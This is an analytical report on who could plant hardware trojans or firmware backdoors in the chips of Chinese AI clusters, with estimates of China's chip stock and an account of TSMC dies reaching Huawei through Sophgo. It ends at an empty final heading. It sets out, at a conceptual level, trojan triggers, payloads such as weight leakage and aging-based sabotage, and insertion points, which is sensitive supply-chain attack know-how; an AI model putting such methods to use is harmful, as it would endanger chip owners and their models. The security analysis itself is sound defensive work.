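# Who could tamper with the chips in Chinese AI clusters, and how American clusters compare

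## How an AI chip is made and where it can be altered

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplication and addition on an enormous scale. AI companies connect thousands of accelerators into clusters to train models and run them for customers. One firm designs the accelerator, another prints the design in silicon, and others supply the memory, join the pieces, build the circuit board and ship the server. The designer keeps issuing software for the chip for years after it ships. Chinese clusters depend on an unusually mixed set of these firms. The research group Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, revealed processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

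Each of these firms could in principle alter what it handles. A *trust point* is a company, site or update channel that the owner must trust because it could alter the hardware. A *hardware compromise* is a deliberate hidden change to a chip, a board or its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) that serves someone other than the owner. The possibility of a compromise is not evidence that one has happened. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there are no openly documented cases of anyone maliciously implanting an exploitable backdoor in hardware. He also calls this the "party line" of a tight-lipped industry, and thinks academic research has shown that such an implant is very possible.

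### Triggers and payloads

Most of that research concerns the *hardware trojan*, a malicious addition or change to a chip's circuits. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides a trojan into a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (the harm that follows). A combinational trigger fires when particular internal signals coincide. A sequential trigger needs a series of events over many clock cycles, and often contains a counter. Factory tests may never produce the right condition. If a trigger requires one exact 64-bit value, a tester that tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

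Three invented examples cover the main kinds of payload.

- **Leaking data.** A circuit beside the network port compares incoming data with a stored number. On a match, it copies pieces of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) into unused bits of outgoing messages.
- **Corrupting results.** A circuit in the multipliers slightly changes one product in every ten billion. Training finishes normally and yields a worse model.
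- **Stopping the chip.** A 56-bit counter adds one at every tick of a 1.5-gigahertz clock and, when full, holds the chip in reset. With uninterrupted power that takes about eighteen months.

The survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) calls a trojan with such a counter a time bomb, and lists leaks and denial of service as the most common attacks. Some trojans have no trigger. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) describes these as always on, and says they stay hidden only if they don't change the chip's normal outputs and act through something else, such as temperature or current.

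### From layout file to running cluster

A design team describes the chip's logic in code, buys ready-made blocks from other firms, and uses design software to turn these into a layout file, a map of every transistor and wire. Most of the map consists of standard cells, small stock patterns that each perform one logical operation. The team's engineers and the suppliers of the blocks and software all have access at this stage. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), lists as threats unsigned plug-ins, break-ins to the design network, and design tools that insert their own circuitry.

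The design stage is probably the best place to plant a trojan, because the designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can tie the trigger to one of them. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, scores conspiracies on a relative scale where 10 means that everyone relevant takes part. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer.

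The layout file then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries. Foundry staff prepare the file and use it to make photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to project each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. The foundry later cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. Any change in the file or the masks appears in every die, and no software update can remove it.

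One person may be able to alter a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee with access to the files could swap one standard cell for another of the same size, after which the ordinary production line would carry the change into silicon. An outsider who broke into the foundry's submission portal could do the same. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tried an insider's attack on a real chip. Acting as a foundry employee who had the finished layout but none of the designer's other files, they inserted a trojan using a standard design-software function meant for late bug fixes. The insertion took a little over an hour, and the trojan worked in every sample they tested. However, their target was a 65-nanometre test chip with four encryption cores, whose regular structure makes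 them easy for an expert to recognise, so the one-hour figure doesn't apply to an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors.

A foundry acting as a company has even more options. It can change the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing the visible layout. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unrestricted control of fabrication. Rekhi and colleagues rank the manufacturer below the designer as a threat, partly because the manufacturer has to add hardware, which makes a trojan easier to find. That argument applies less well to swapped cells, which take up no extra room.

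The next stage is testing. A dishonest tester cannot add a circuit but can falsify results to hide one, which is why Rekhi and colleagues class testing as security-critical. Testers are not always independent of the people who build the part. Nvidia, for example, uses contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor in the same package. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A memory maker controls its own production, so it could alter its silicon in the same ways as any other chip manufacturer. In advanced packaging, a specialist mounts the processor dies and the HBM on an interposer, usually a passive slab of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks. A packager could substitute a die,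 but could not change the design of a finished one. Scott Best of the chip firm Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a package of parts from several vendors is, to a large degree, only as secure as its least secure part.

After packaging, an attacker has to compromise the hardware without altering the chip's transistors. Contract manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board with power regulators, controllers and network chips, and any of these could be a lookalike with an extra function. Areno thinks an odd power draw might reveal such a part, but a purely visual check would not. Someone must also load cryptographic keys onto each chip and set its electrical fuses, which lock the functions used for testing. A weak key or a wrongly set fuse gives an attacker a way into the chip.

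After the most thorough tests are over, the hardware is shipped, and carriers and warehouse staff can reach it. Firmware can be changed for the longest time. Areno found in 2020 that much of it runs without any check that it is genuine. Digital signatures prevent outsiders from changing the firmware undetected, but whoever holds the signing key can still change it. The owner therefore has to trust the vendor for as long as they install its updates.

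Owners can check some of this when the chips arrive. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, partly to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. They also warn that anyone able to modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

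### What an attacker needs

Besides having access to the part, an attacker must know its design well enough to change it usefully, know where the part will end up, and have a way to trigger the change or get information out.

An attacker can tamper with a chip while knowing little about its design. Perez and Pagliarini assumed an attacker who could recognise one encryption core and understood nothing else on the chip. An accelerator's arithmetic units repeat in large grids, so a foundry engineer could probably recognise them too. Stealing weights requires more knowledge, because the attacker has to know where the weights pass through the chip and how to get them off it.

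The earlier a trojan is inserted, the more widely it spreads and the less it costs, according to the survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*. But early insertion also makes it harder to control which customers receive the trojan. A government that had one put into the layout of a globally sold chip would also be putting it into its own country's data centres, and would have to rely on the trigger to keep it from activating there. A warehouse worker with a crate addressed to one customer could target that customer precisely, but would reach perhaps a few hundred chips.

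Triggering an altered chip and extracting information from it both depend on the cluster's connections. If a cluster answers questions from the public, a query could carry the trigger and a reply could carry stolen information. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet closes both routes. A trigger might still get in with training data that the owner copies across, but stolen information would have no similar way out.

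The size of a model's weights also makes them harder to steal. Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about three months to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, even if the link carried nothing else. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan doesn't use the network. It leaks an encryption key through small changes in the chip's power draw, two bits per reading. A 128-bit key takes 64 readings, while the trillion-byte model would take four trillion, and someone has to measure the chip's power in either case.

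Sabotage doesn't require any communication with the chip, because a counter inside it can trigger the attack and the attacker doesn't need to get data out. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated an attack that doesn't even need a counter. The basic adding circuit in a multiplier takes three input bits. Their order doesn't change the sum, but it affects which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress, and stressed transistors slow down with age. The attacker, a foundry or a supplier of design blocks, rewires a few adders on the chip's slowest paths so that their inputs are in the most damaging order. The chip passes its tests because its answers are still correct, but years later some signals arrive too late and cause wrong answers.

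After four simulated years, average accuracy losses were 51% for image-recognition networks, 26% for networks that work on graphs and 14% for transformers, the type behind language models. The simulation modeled a generic accelerator, not a commercial chip. The attacker cannot time the damage to a particular day, may never learn whether the method worked, and loses much of its effect if the owner replaces the hardware early. Still, the method needs nothing extra to meet the fourth requirement, and a cap on outgoing data does not prevent it.

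### What does not count as compromise

Export controls leave a Chinese company with fewer or weaker chips but, unlike tampering, change nothing inside the chips it already has. Nvidia reported that by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, the controls had effectively shut it out of China's market for data-centre computing.

Poor quality is also different from compromise, which, as used here, requires intent. Manufacturing defects occur at random, and larger dies are more likely to contain one, which lowers the yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. A defective chip that goes undetected can produce the same wrong results as a sabotaged one, so the errors alone don't show the cause. Intent is even harder to judge in design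 flaws. Maarten Bron of the security firm Riscure told Semiconductor Engineering that some people see Spectre and Meltdown, two famous processor vulnerabilities, as unforeseen results of old design choices, while others insist that they are backdoors.

A control function that the maker discloses also falls outside the definition. An example is location verification, which lets a chip's seller or a government check roughly where the chip is. A buyer who dislikes the function can examine it, negotiate over it or buy something else. Disclosure does not remove the trust point, however, because a channel that carries one kind of command might carry others.

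### Foreign and hostile suppliers

A foreign supplier may be hostile to one chip owner and not to another, depending on whether the supplier, its government, or anyone able to pressure its staff has a reason to harm that owner. TSMC is foreign to both China and the United States, but Taiwan relies on American arms and political support, while China claims the island as its territory. An American owner of TSMC-made chips therefore has to worry mainly about Chinese agents inside the company, whereas a Chinese owner has to consider that TSMC's management might cooperate with Washington.

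The difference between American and Chinese clusters grows along the supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines what it would take for rival states to trust the same data centre, and lists Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the firms that must not have introduced vulnerabilities. Of these four, only TSMC is foreign to an American owner, while all four are foreign to a Chinese owner and three are under the jurisdiction of the United States, China's main rival.

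Buying from a domestic supplier does not rule out tampering. Matthew Hicks, who studies hardware trojans at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that an American foundry would have to reckon with spies and with staff whom others can "leverage". The same is true of SMIC, China's leading foundry. A Chinese cluster owner has some reason to worry about a bribed engineer with access to SMIC's layout files, though little reason to fear the company itself.

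## What Chinese AI clusters are made of

A supplier's importance to Chinese AI depends first on how many of its chips are running there. Nobody publishes a register of these chips, so analysts estimate the numbers from company filings, court cases, news reports and market research. Some estimates cover the installed stock, meaning all the chips owners have accumulated, and others cover a single year's additions. Nvidia's share of annual additions has fallen quickly, but Nvidia still has the largest share of the installed stock.

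### The installed stock

The most detailed public count of AI chips in China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. It runs to roughly the end of 2025 and puts the total inside China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the theoretical computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts convert another chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit rate instead.

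| Maker | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, bought legally | 441,000 | 24% |
| Nvidia, smuggled | 452,000 | 25% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 39% |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 71,000 | 4% |
| Cambricon | 44,000 | 2% |
| Hygon | 27,000 | 1% |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 26,000 | 1% |
| Other Chinese makers | 37,000 | 2% |
| AMD | 22,000 | 1% |

The table treats all smuggled chips as Nvidia's, which is nearly right. On these figures, Nvidia supplied about half of the computing power in China, but the smuggled amount is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for that amount is 194,000 to 1.3 million, which would put Nvidia's share between about 41% and 66%. The median in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000, which would put Nvidia's share at 54%.

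By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power. Its ranking excludes smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's figures also put Huawei well ahead when those chips are left out.

The H20 makes up a larger share of China's AI chips than of their computing power. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Each does arithmetic at only about 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count for 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as much as 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. This measure understates the H20's usefulness, because its memory is fast and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer users.

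Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's median estimate for these chips is about one million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Companies that rent chips must also trust whoever owns and runs the data centre. The table excludes chips rented abroad.

### What buyers are adding

The widely quoted 2025 shares of accelerator cards shipped in China, 55% for Nvidia and 41% for Chinese makers, come from a report by the market-research firm IDC that Reuters reviewed. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reproduces the figures. Suppliers shipped about 4 million cards that year. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, Chinese companies 1.65 million and AMD 160,000. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of the Chinese companies' total. The shares count every card equally, regardless of its performance.

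*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, which Reuters also saw. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei's 28% share compares with about 20% in all of 2025. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head stayed near 7%, while Cambricon rose from 3% to 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin from 3% to 4% and Hygon from 2% to 3%.

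IDC's figure of 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in 2025 alone is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's count of only about 1.9 million legal purchases of Nvidia's AI chips across all years. IDC may be including cheaper Nvidia cards, smuggled ones, or both. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2026 data, IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34% market share, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300. The figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that Nvidia's sales are declining than as a measure of how much it still sells.

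The estimates for Huawei agree much more closely. Epoch AI puts its 2025 production at 800,000 chips, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected 805,000. Some of that agreement may come from shared sources.

Large buyers use chips from several suppliers. Huawei is the biggest domestic supplier to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, followed by Cambricon and the start-up Iluvatar CoreX, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Each supplier issues its own firmware, so ByteDance has to trust all three.

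### Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory

Two Ascend chips of the same generation can contain memory from different countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and divides them by where their memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
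| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei split the 950 into two versions because HBM is scarce. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt (prefill), then writes its reply piece by piece (decode). Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, while decode depends on fast memory because the chip has to reread the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

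Epoch AI built the estimate by working out how many chips each supply of memory could support. For the 950PR it adopted Huawei's reported plan of 750,000. For the 910C it started from a stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, that Chinese companies had built up by the end of 2024. The rest is subtraction:

- If Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, it had 166.4 million gigabytes.
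- Its earlier chips, 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128, used 121.6 million. That includes the memory lost in packaging, where Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails.
- The remaining 44.8 million gigabytes fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 work.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

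The figure for 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on forecasts of how much production the memory maker CXMT would devote to HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all the HBM from a smaller company, XMC, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend. It also assumes 96 gigabytes per chip. If Huawei shipped only the 144-gigabyte version, the same memory would equip about 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

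The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI took the published revenue of two distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling HBM, treated all revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the number of 910Cs falls from 430,000 to 300,000; at 90% it rises to 560,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives the total some support but doesn't confirm the mix. If IDC is right about the first half of the year, Huawei needs to ship another 928,000 chips in the second half to reach that total. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, so its numbers are especially vulnerable to delay.

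Earlier forecasts of Huawei's output have been wrong. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory as a workaround but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei's first-half shipments put it on pace to pass a million anyway, probably in large part because the 950PR uses slower memory.

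### How much of that output carries foreign HBM

The 430,000 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory add up to 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 34% by number.

The share is higher when measured by computing power, because each older 910C counts as more of an H100 than a 950 does. A 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C lacks the same 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead. Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100, or roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second against the H100's 989 trillion. With those values, chips with foreign HBM provide 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 43%. ChinaTalk's figures imply a slightly lower value for the 910C, 0.77, which still gives 43%.

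Epoch AI's assumption about the stockpile affects the foreign share far more than the conversion does. Depending on whether Huawei's part of the stockpile is 70% or 90%, the foreign share ranges from 36% to 49% of computing power and from 28% to 39% of chips.

These percentages cover only the HBM in one company's production in one year, so they leave out foreign processor dies and network chips. They may also understate how much of the memory is foreign, because TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how it makes the memory for either version of the 950. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory could come from CXMT. It also thinks this memory isn't HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Most importantly, the 43% measures dependence rather than the probability of tampering.

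The foreign share is higher among all the Ascends in use than for 2026 alone. Chinese companies had made very little HBM before that year, so nearly all the older Ascends must carry foreign stacks. If the older Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's figure of 701,000 H100-equivalents are all still running, about two-thirds of Huawei's computing power in China will use foreign HBM at the end of 2026. That proportion should fall as the stockpile runs out, unless smuggling grows.

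### Two Huawei systems

The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, closely enough that software can treat them as one large machine. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei uses copper cables within each rack and optical links between racks. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, compared with 900 in the Blackwell version of the NVL72. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. On paper, a CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 303 H100s, compared with about 180 for 72 of Nvidia's B200s.

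One CloudMatrix system contains 768 processor dies and about 3,072 stacks of HBM. If its chips match the 910C from the teardown, all of the processor dies came from TSMC and all of the memory came from Korea. But SMIC has also made dies for the 910C, so two CloudMatrix systems with the same specifications may contain processor dies from different foundries. Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC makes the system's switch chips, which route data between the processors, for shell companies acting for Huawei. An owner would have to trace or open the parts to find out which foundries made them.

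The data centre that the AI company DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia would use a larger share of Chinese parts. People familiar with the plan say DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The chips would fill only part of the project, which is eventually meant to draw power on a gigawatt scale. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) places the data centre in the city of Ulanqab.

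This is still a plan, and its timing depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. The order equals half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. TrendForce reports a price of more than 250,000 yuan per card, so the order would cost over 40 billion yuan. The site's rated computing power would be only about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to make most of the 950's processor dies. If DeepSeek received the same mix of memory as other buyers, about 120,000 of its chips would have Chinese HBM and 40,000 would have smuggled HBM. DeepSeek would depend less on TSMC and the Korean memory makers than a CloudMatrix owner does, but it would still depend on Huawei, which designs the chips and supplies their firmware.

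### Training and serving

DeepSeek intends to use the Inner Mongolia chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plan to train on them. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, also published in The Straits Times as *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), reported that leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips and then ran their models on more domestic ones. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the same split. The move to domestic chips for inference is recent. A year before the Bloomberg article, Patel and colleagues found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

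Software is one reason training has been slower to move. Laboratories have built their models and tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. One researcher estimated that moving a project to Ascend could add at least 50% to its time and cost, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

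Some laboratories train on Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained that way and reports that more laboratories are trying domestic hardware for earlier phases of training. Bolder claims appeared in December 2026. *Empresas chinas de IA entrenan y operan modelos avanzados* (TransMedia, 2026) credits DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, with training and running advanced models without Nvidia. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that developers are training more models on homegrown chips, though one of its examples, a Huawei plug-in for the program vLLM, concerns inference.

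These reports don't outweigh the evidence for Nvidia, because a laboratory can train one model, or one phase of a model, on Ascend and still use Nvidia for the most demanding work. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, November 2026) reported on research that reached a conclusion similar to Bloomberg's: Chinese companies appear to have trained their biggest models on Nvidia chips that American rules barred from export.

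Some of the training may also take place abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with China. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run mainly communicate with one another inside the data centre. American policy may be a bigger obstacle. Parekh's newsletter edition *AI* (2026) recounts how the American government and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. If those measures work, more training will have to move to Huawei hardware.

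For now, a typical leading Chinese model depends on two supply chains, because it is trained on Nvidia chips and often runs on Ascends when it answers users. Both kinds of chip hold the model's weights, so a thief could reach the weights by compromising either. Sabotage during training could permanently damage the model and every copy of it, while sabotage of the serving chips would spoil only the answers those chips produce.

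## Ascend dies made by TSMC and bought through an intermediary

Huawei built much of its recent AI hardware from TSMC dies, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020. It got the dies through an intermediary, a company that buys for a hidden customer. American lawmakers and analysts identify the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denies having done business with Huawei. TSMC made millions of these AI dies and says it did not know who they were really for.

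### From the 2020 cut-off to the teardowns

Huawei used to buy from TSMC openly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, says Huawei planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI accelerator in 2020. Huawei expected strong demand because Beijing had ordered government agencies to drop foreign technology within three years. Washington then tightened its restrictions on Huawei, which apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American technology. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Further American rules in 2022 and 2023 were meant to stop every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips from using TSMC's factories.

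Sophgo is an ally of Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), chairman John Moolenaar wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Sophgo ordered the wafers as if the chips were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. He added that a Chinese company could then simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user.

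The scheme came to light in October 2024, after the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. On 18 October, after the news site The Information reported an American investigation, TSMC said it complied with export controls and would act promptly if it had reason to suspect a problem (Taipei Times, 2024). Five days later it said it had notified the American government, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC notifies U.S. of reported use of its chip in Huawei product* (2024). Li counted two such notifications in *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities*.

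That month, Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China 7 nm or more advanced chips that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

A year after the first discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This is consistent with the 910C's design, which combines two of the dies that Huawei used singly in the 910B.

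### The investigation and the rules that followed

*TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, an April 2025 Reuters article carried by BusinessWorld, is the best account of TSMC's legal position. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a billion-dollar fine would require sales of at least $500 million.

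Some later writers treat the fine as settled. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) says that the government was fining TSMC $1 billion. In a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but his only source was the Reuters article about a possible fine.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that TSMC had still not paid. In February the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks that as the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The highest was Seagate's $300 million penalty in 2023, so BIS had not imposed a billion-dollar penalty by February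 2026. In August Moolenaar himself called the TSMC penalty "potential". On 16 November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) praised their record on chip smuggling and export penalties in a statement that did not mention TSMC. The statement mainly concerned another company, so the omission is weak evidence, but the case appears to be still open.

The government changed the rules more quickly. Since January 2025, its Foundry Due Diligence Rule has required foundries to presume that any chip made on a 14- or 16-nanometre process or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the rule relied on a licence requirement in a separate regulation, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. She argued that foundries could therefore once again supply unvetted intermediaries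 in third countries. Moolenaar raised the same problem but wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept to the rule.

On 19 November 2026 BIS kept the worldwide reach of its chip controls and narrowed the ways a foundry can clear a chip from an unapproved designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them. Huawei may still be able to get chips through an approved designer, since CSIS warned in 2025 that such a designer might be tempted to buy for it.

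These rules should make covert orders rarer. They also require foundries to find out more about each chip and its buyer, so if a covert order gets through, someone at the foundry is more likely to know what the chip is for.

### How many dies Huawei got

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie put the number at 2.9 million and the total price at about $500 million, or roughly $170 per die. Analysts now usually use the 2.9 million figure, which is compatible with the officials' "more than 2 million".

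Patel, Nishball and Xie calculated that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Those totals use every die, so they don't allow for losses in packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

Huawei stockpiled finished but unpackaged dies in a die bank and drew on it as memory became available. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated how many Ascends Huawei had shipped in 2024 and would ship in 2025. The table converts their figures into dies, treating all the 2024 chips as 910Bs, although Patel and colleagues say only that most were.

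| Chips | Number | Dies needed before losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, all types | 507,000 | 507,000 |
| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 1,306,000 |
| 2025, 910B | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| Total | 1,312,000 | 1,965,000 |

If almost half of the 2024 chips were 910Cs instead, the total rises to about 2.2 million dies, and packaging losses of 20% to 25% raise it to between 2.5 and 3.0 million. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied all or nearly all of the Ascends Huawei shipped in those two years. Huawei accounted for 39% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count of chips in China, so in the extreme case, that entire share runs on dies made by TSMC.

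That extreme case is unlikely, because SMIC was making dies for the same chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's 2025 output to be enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. If they were right, Huawei had more dies than it could use and could choose which foundry's dies to package. Each SMIC die it packaged left a TSMC die in its stockpile for later use. Shipment figures count finished chips, so they don't show which foundry's dies Huawei used.

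Teardowns don't establish what share of the chips had TSMC dies either. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, the American government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, and every one contained TSMC dies. This is good evidence that TSMC dies were common, but a small sample can miss a sizeable minority. If SMIC had supplied a quarter of all the chips, a random sample of ten would still contain only TSMC dies about one time in eighteen. The real samples weren't random, and may have come disproportionately from early batches.

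Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies to run out within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. It is probably almost gone, but nobody has published a count since, and SMIC dies could have made it last longer. Making the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take about 1.1 million more dies if one package in five fails. On the same assumption, production over the three years would take 3.5 to 3.9 million dies, more than TSMC supplied, so SMIC would have to provide at least about a fifth of them. Huawei would still be exposed to TSMC after the stockpile ran out, because the chips already in clusters may run for years.

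### What an attacker at TSMC had and lacked

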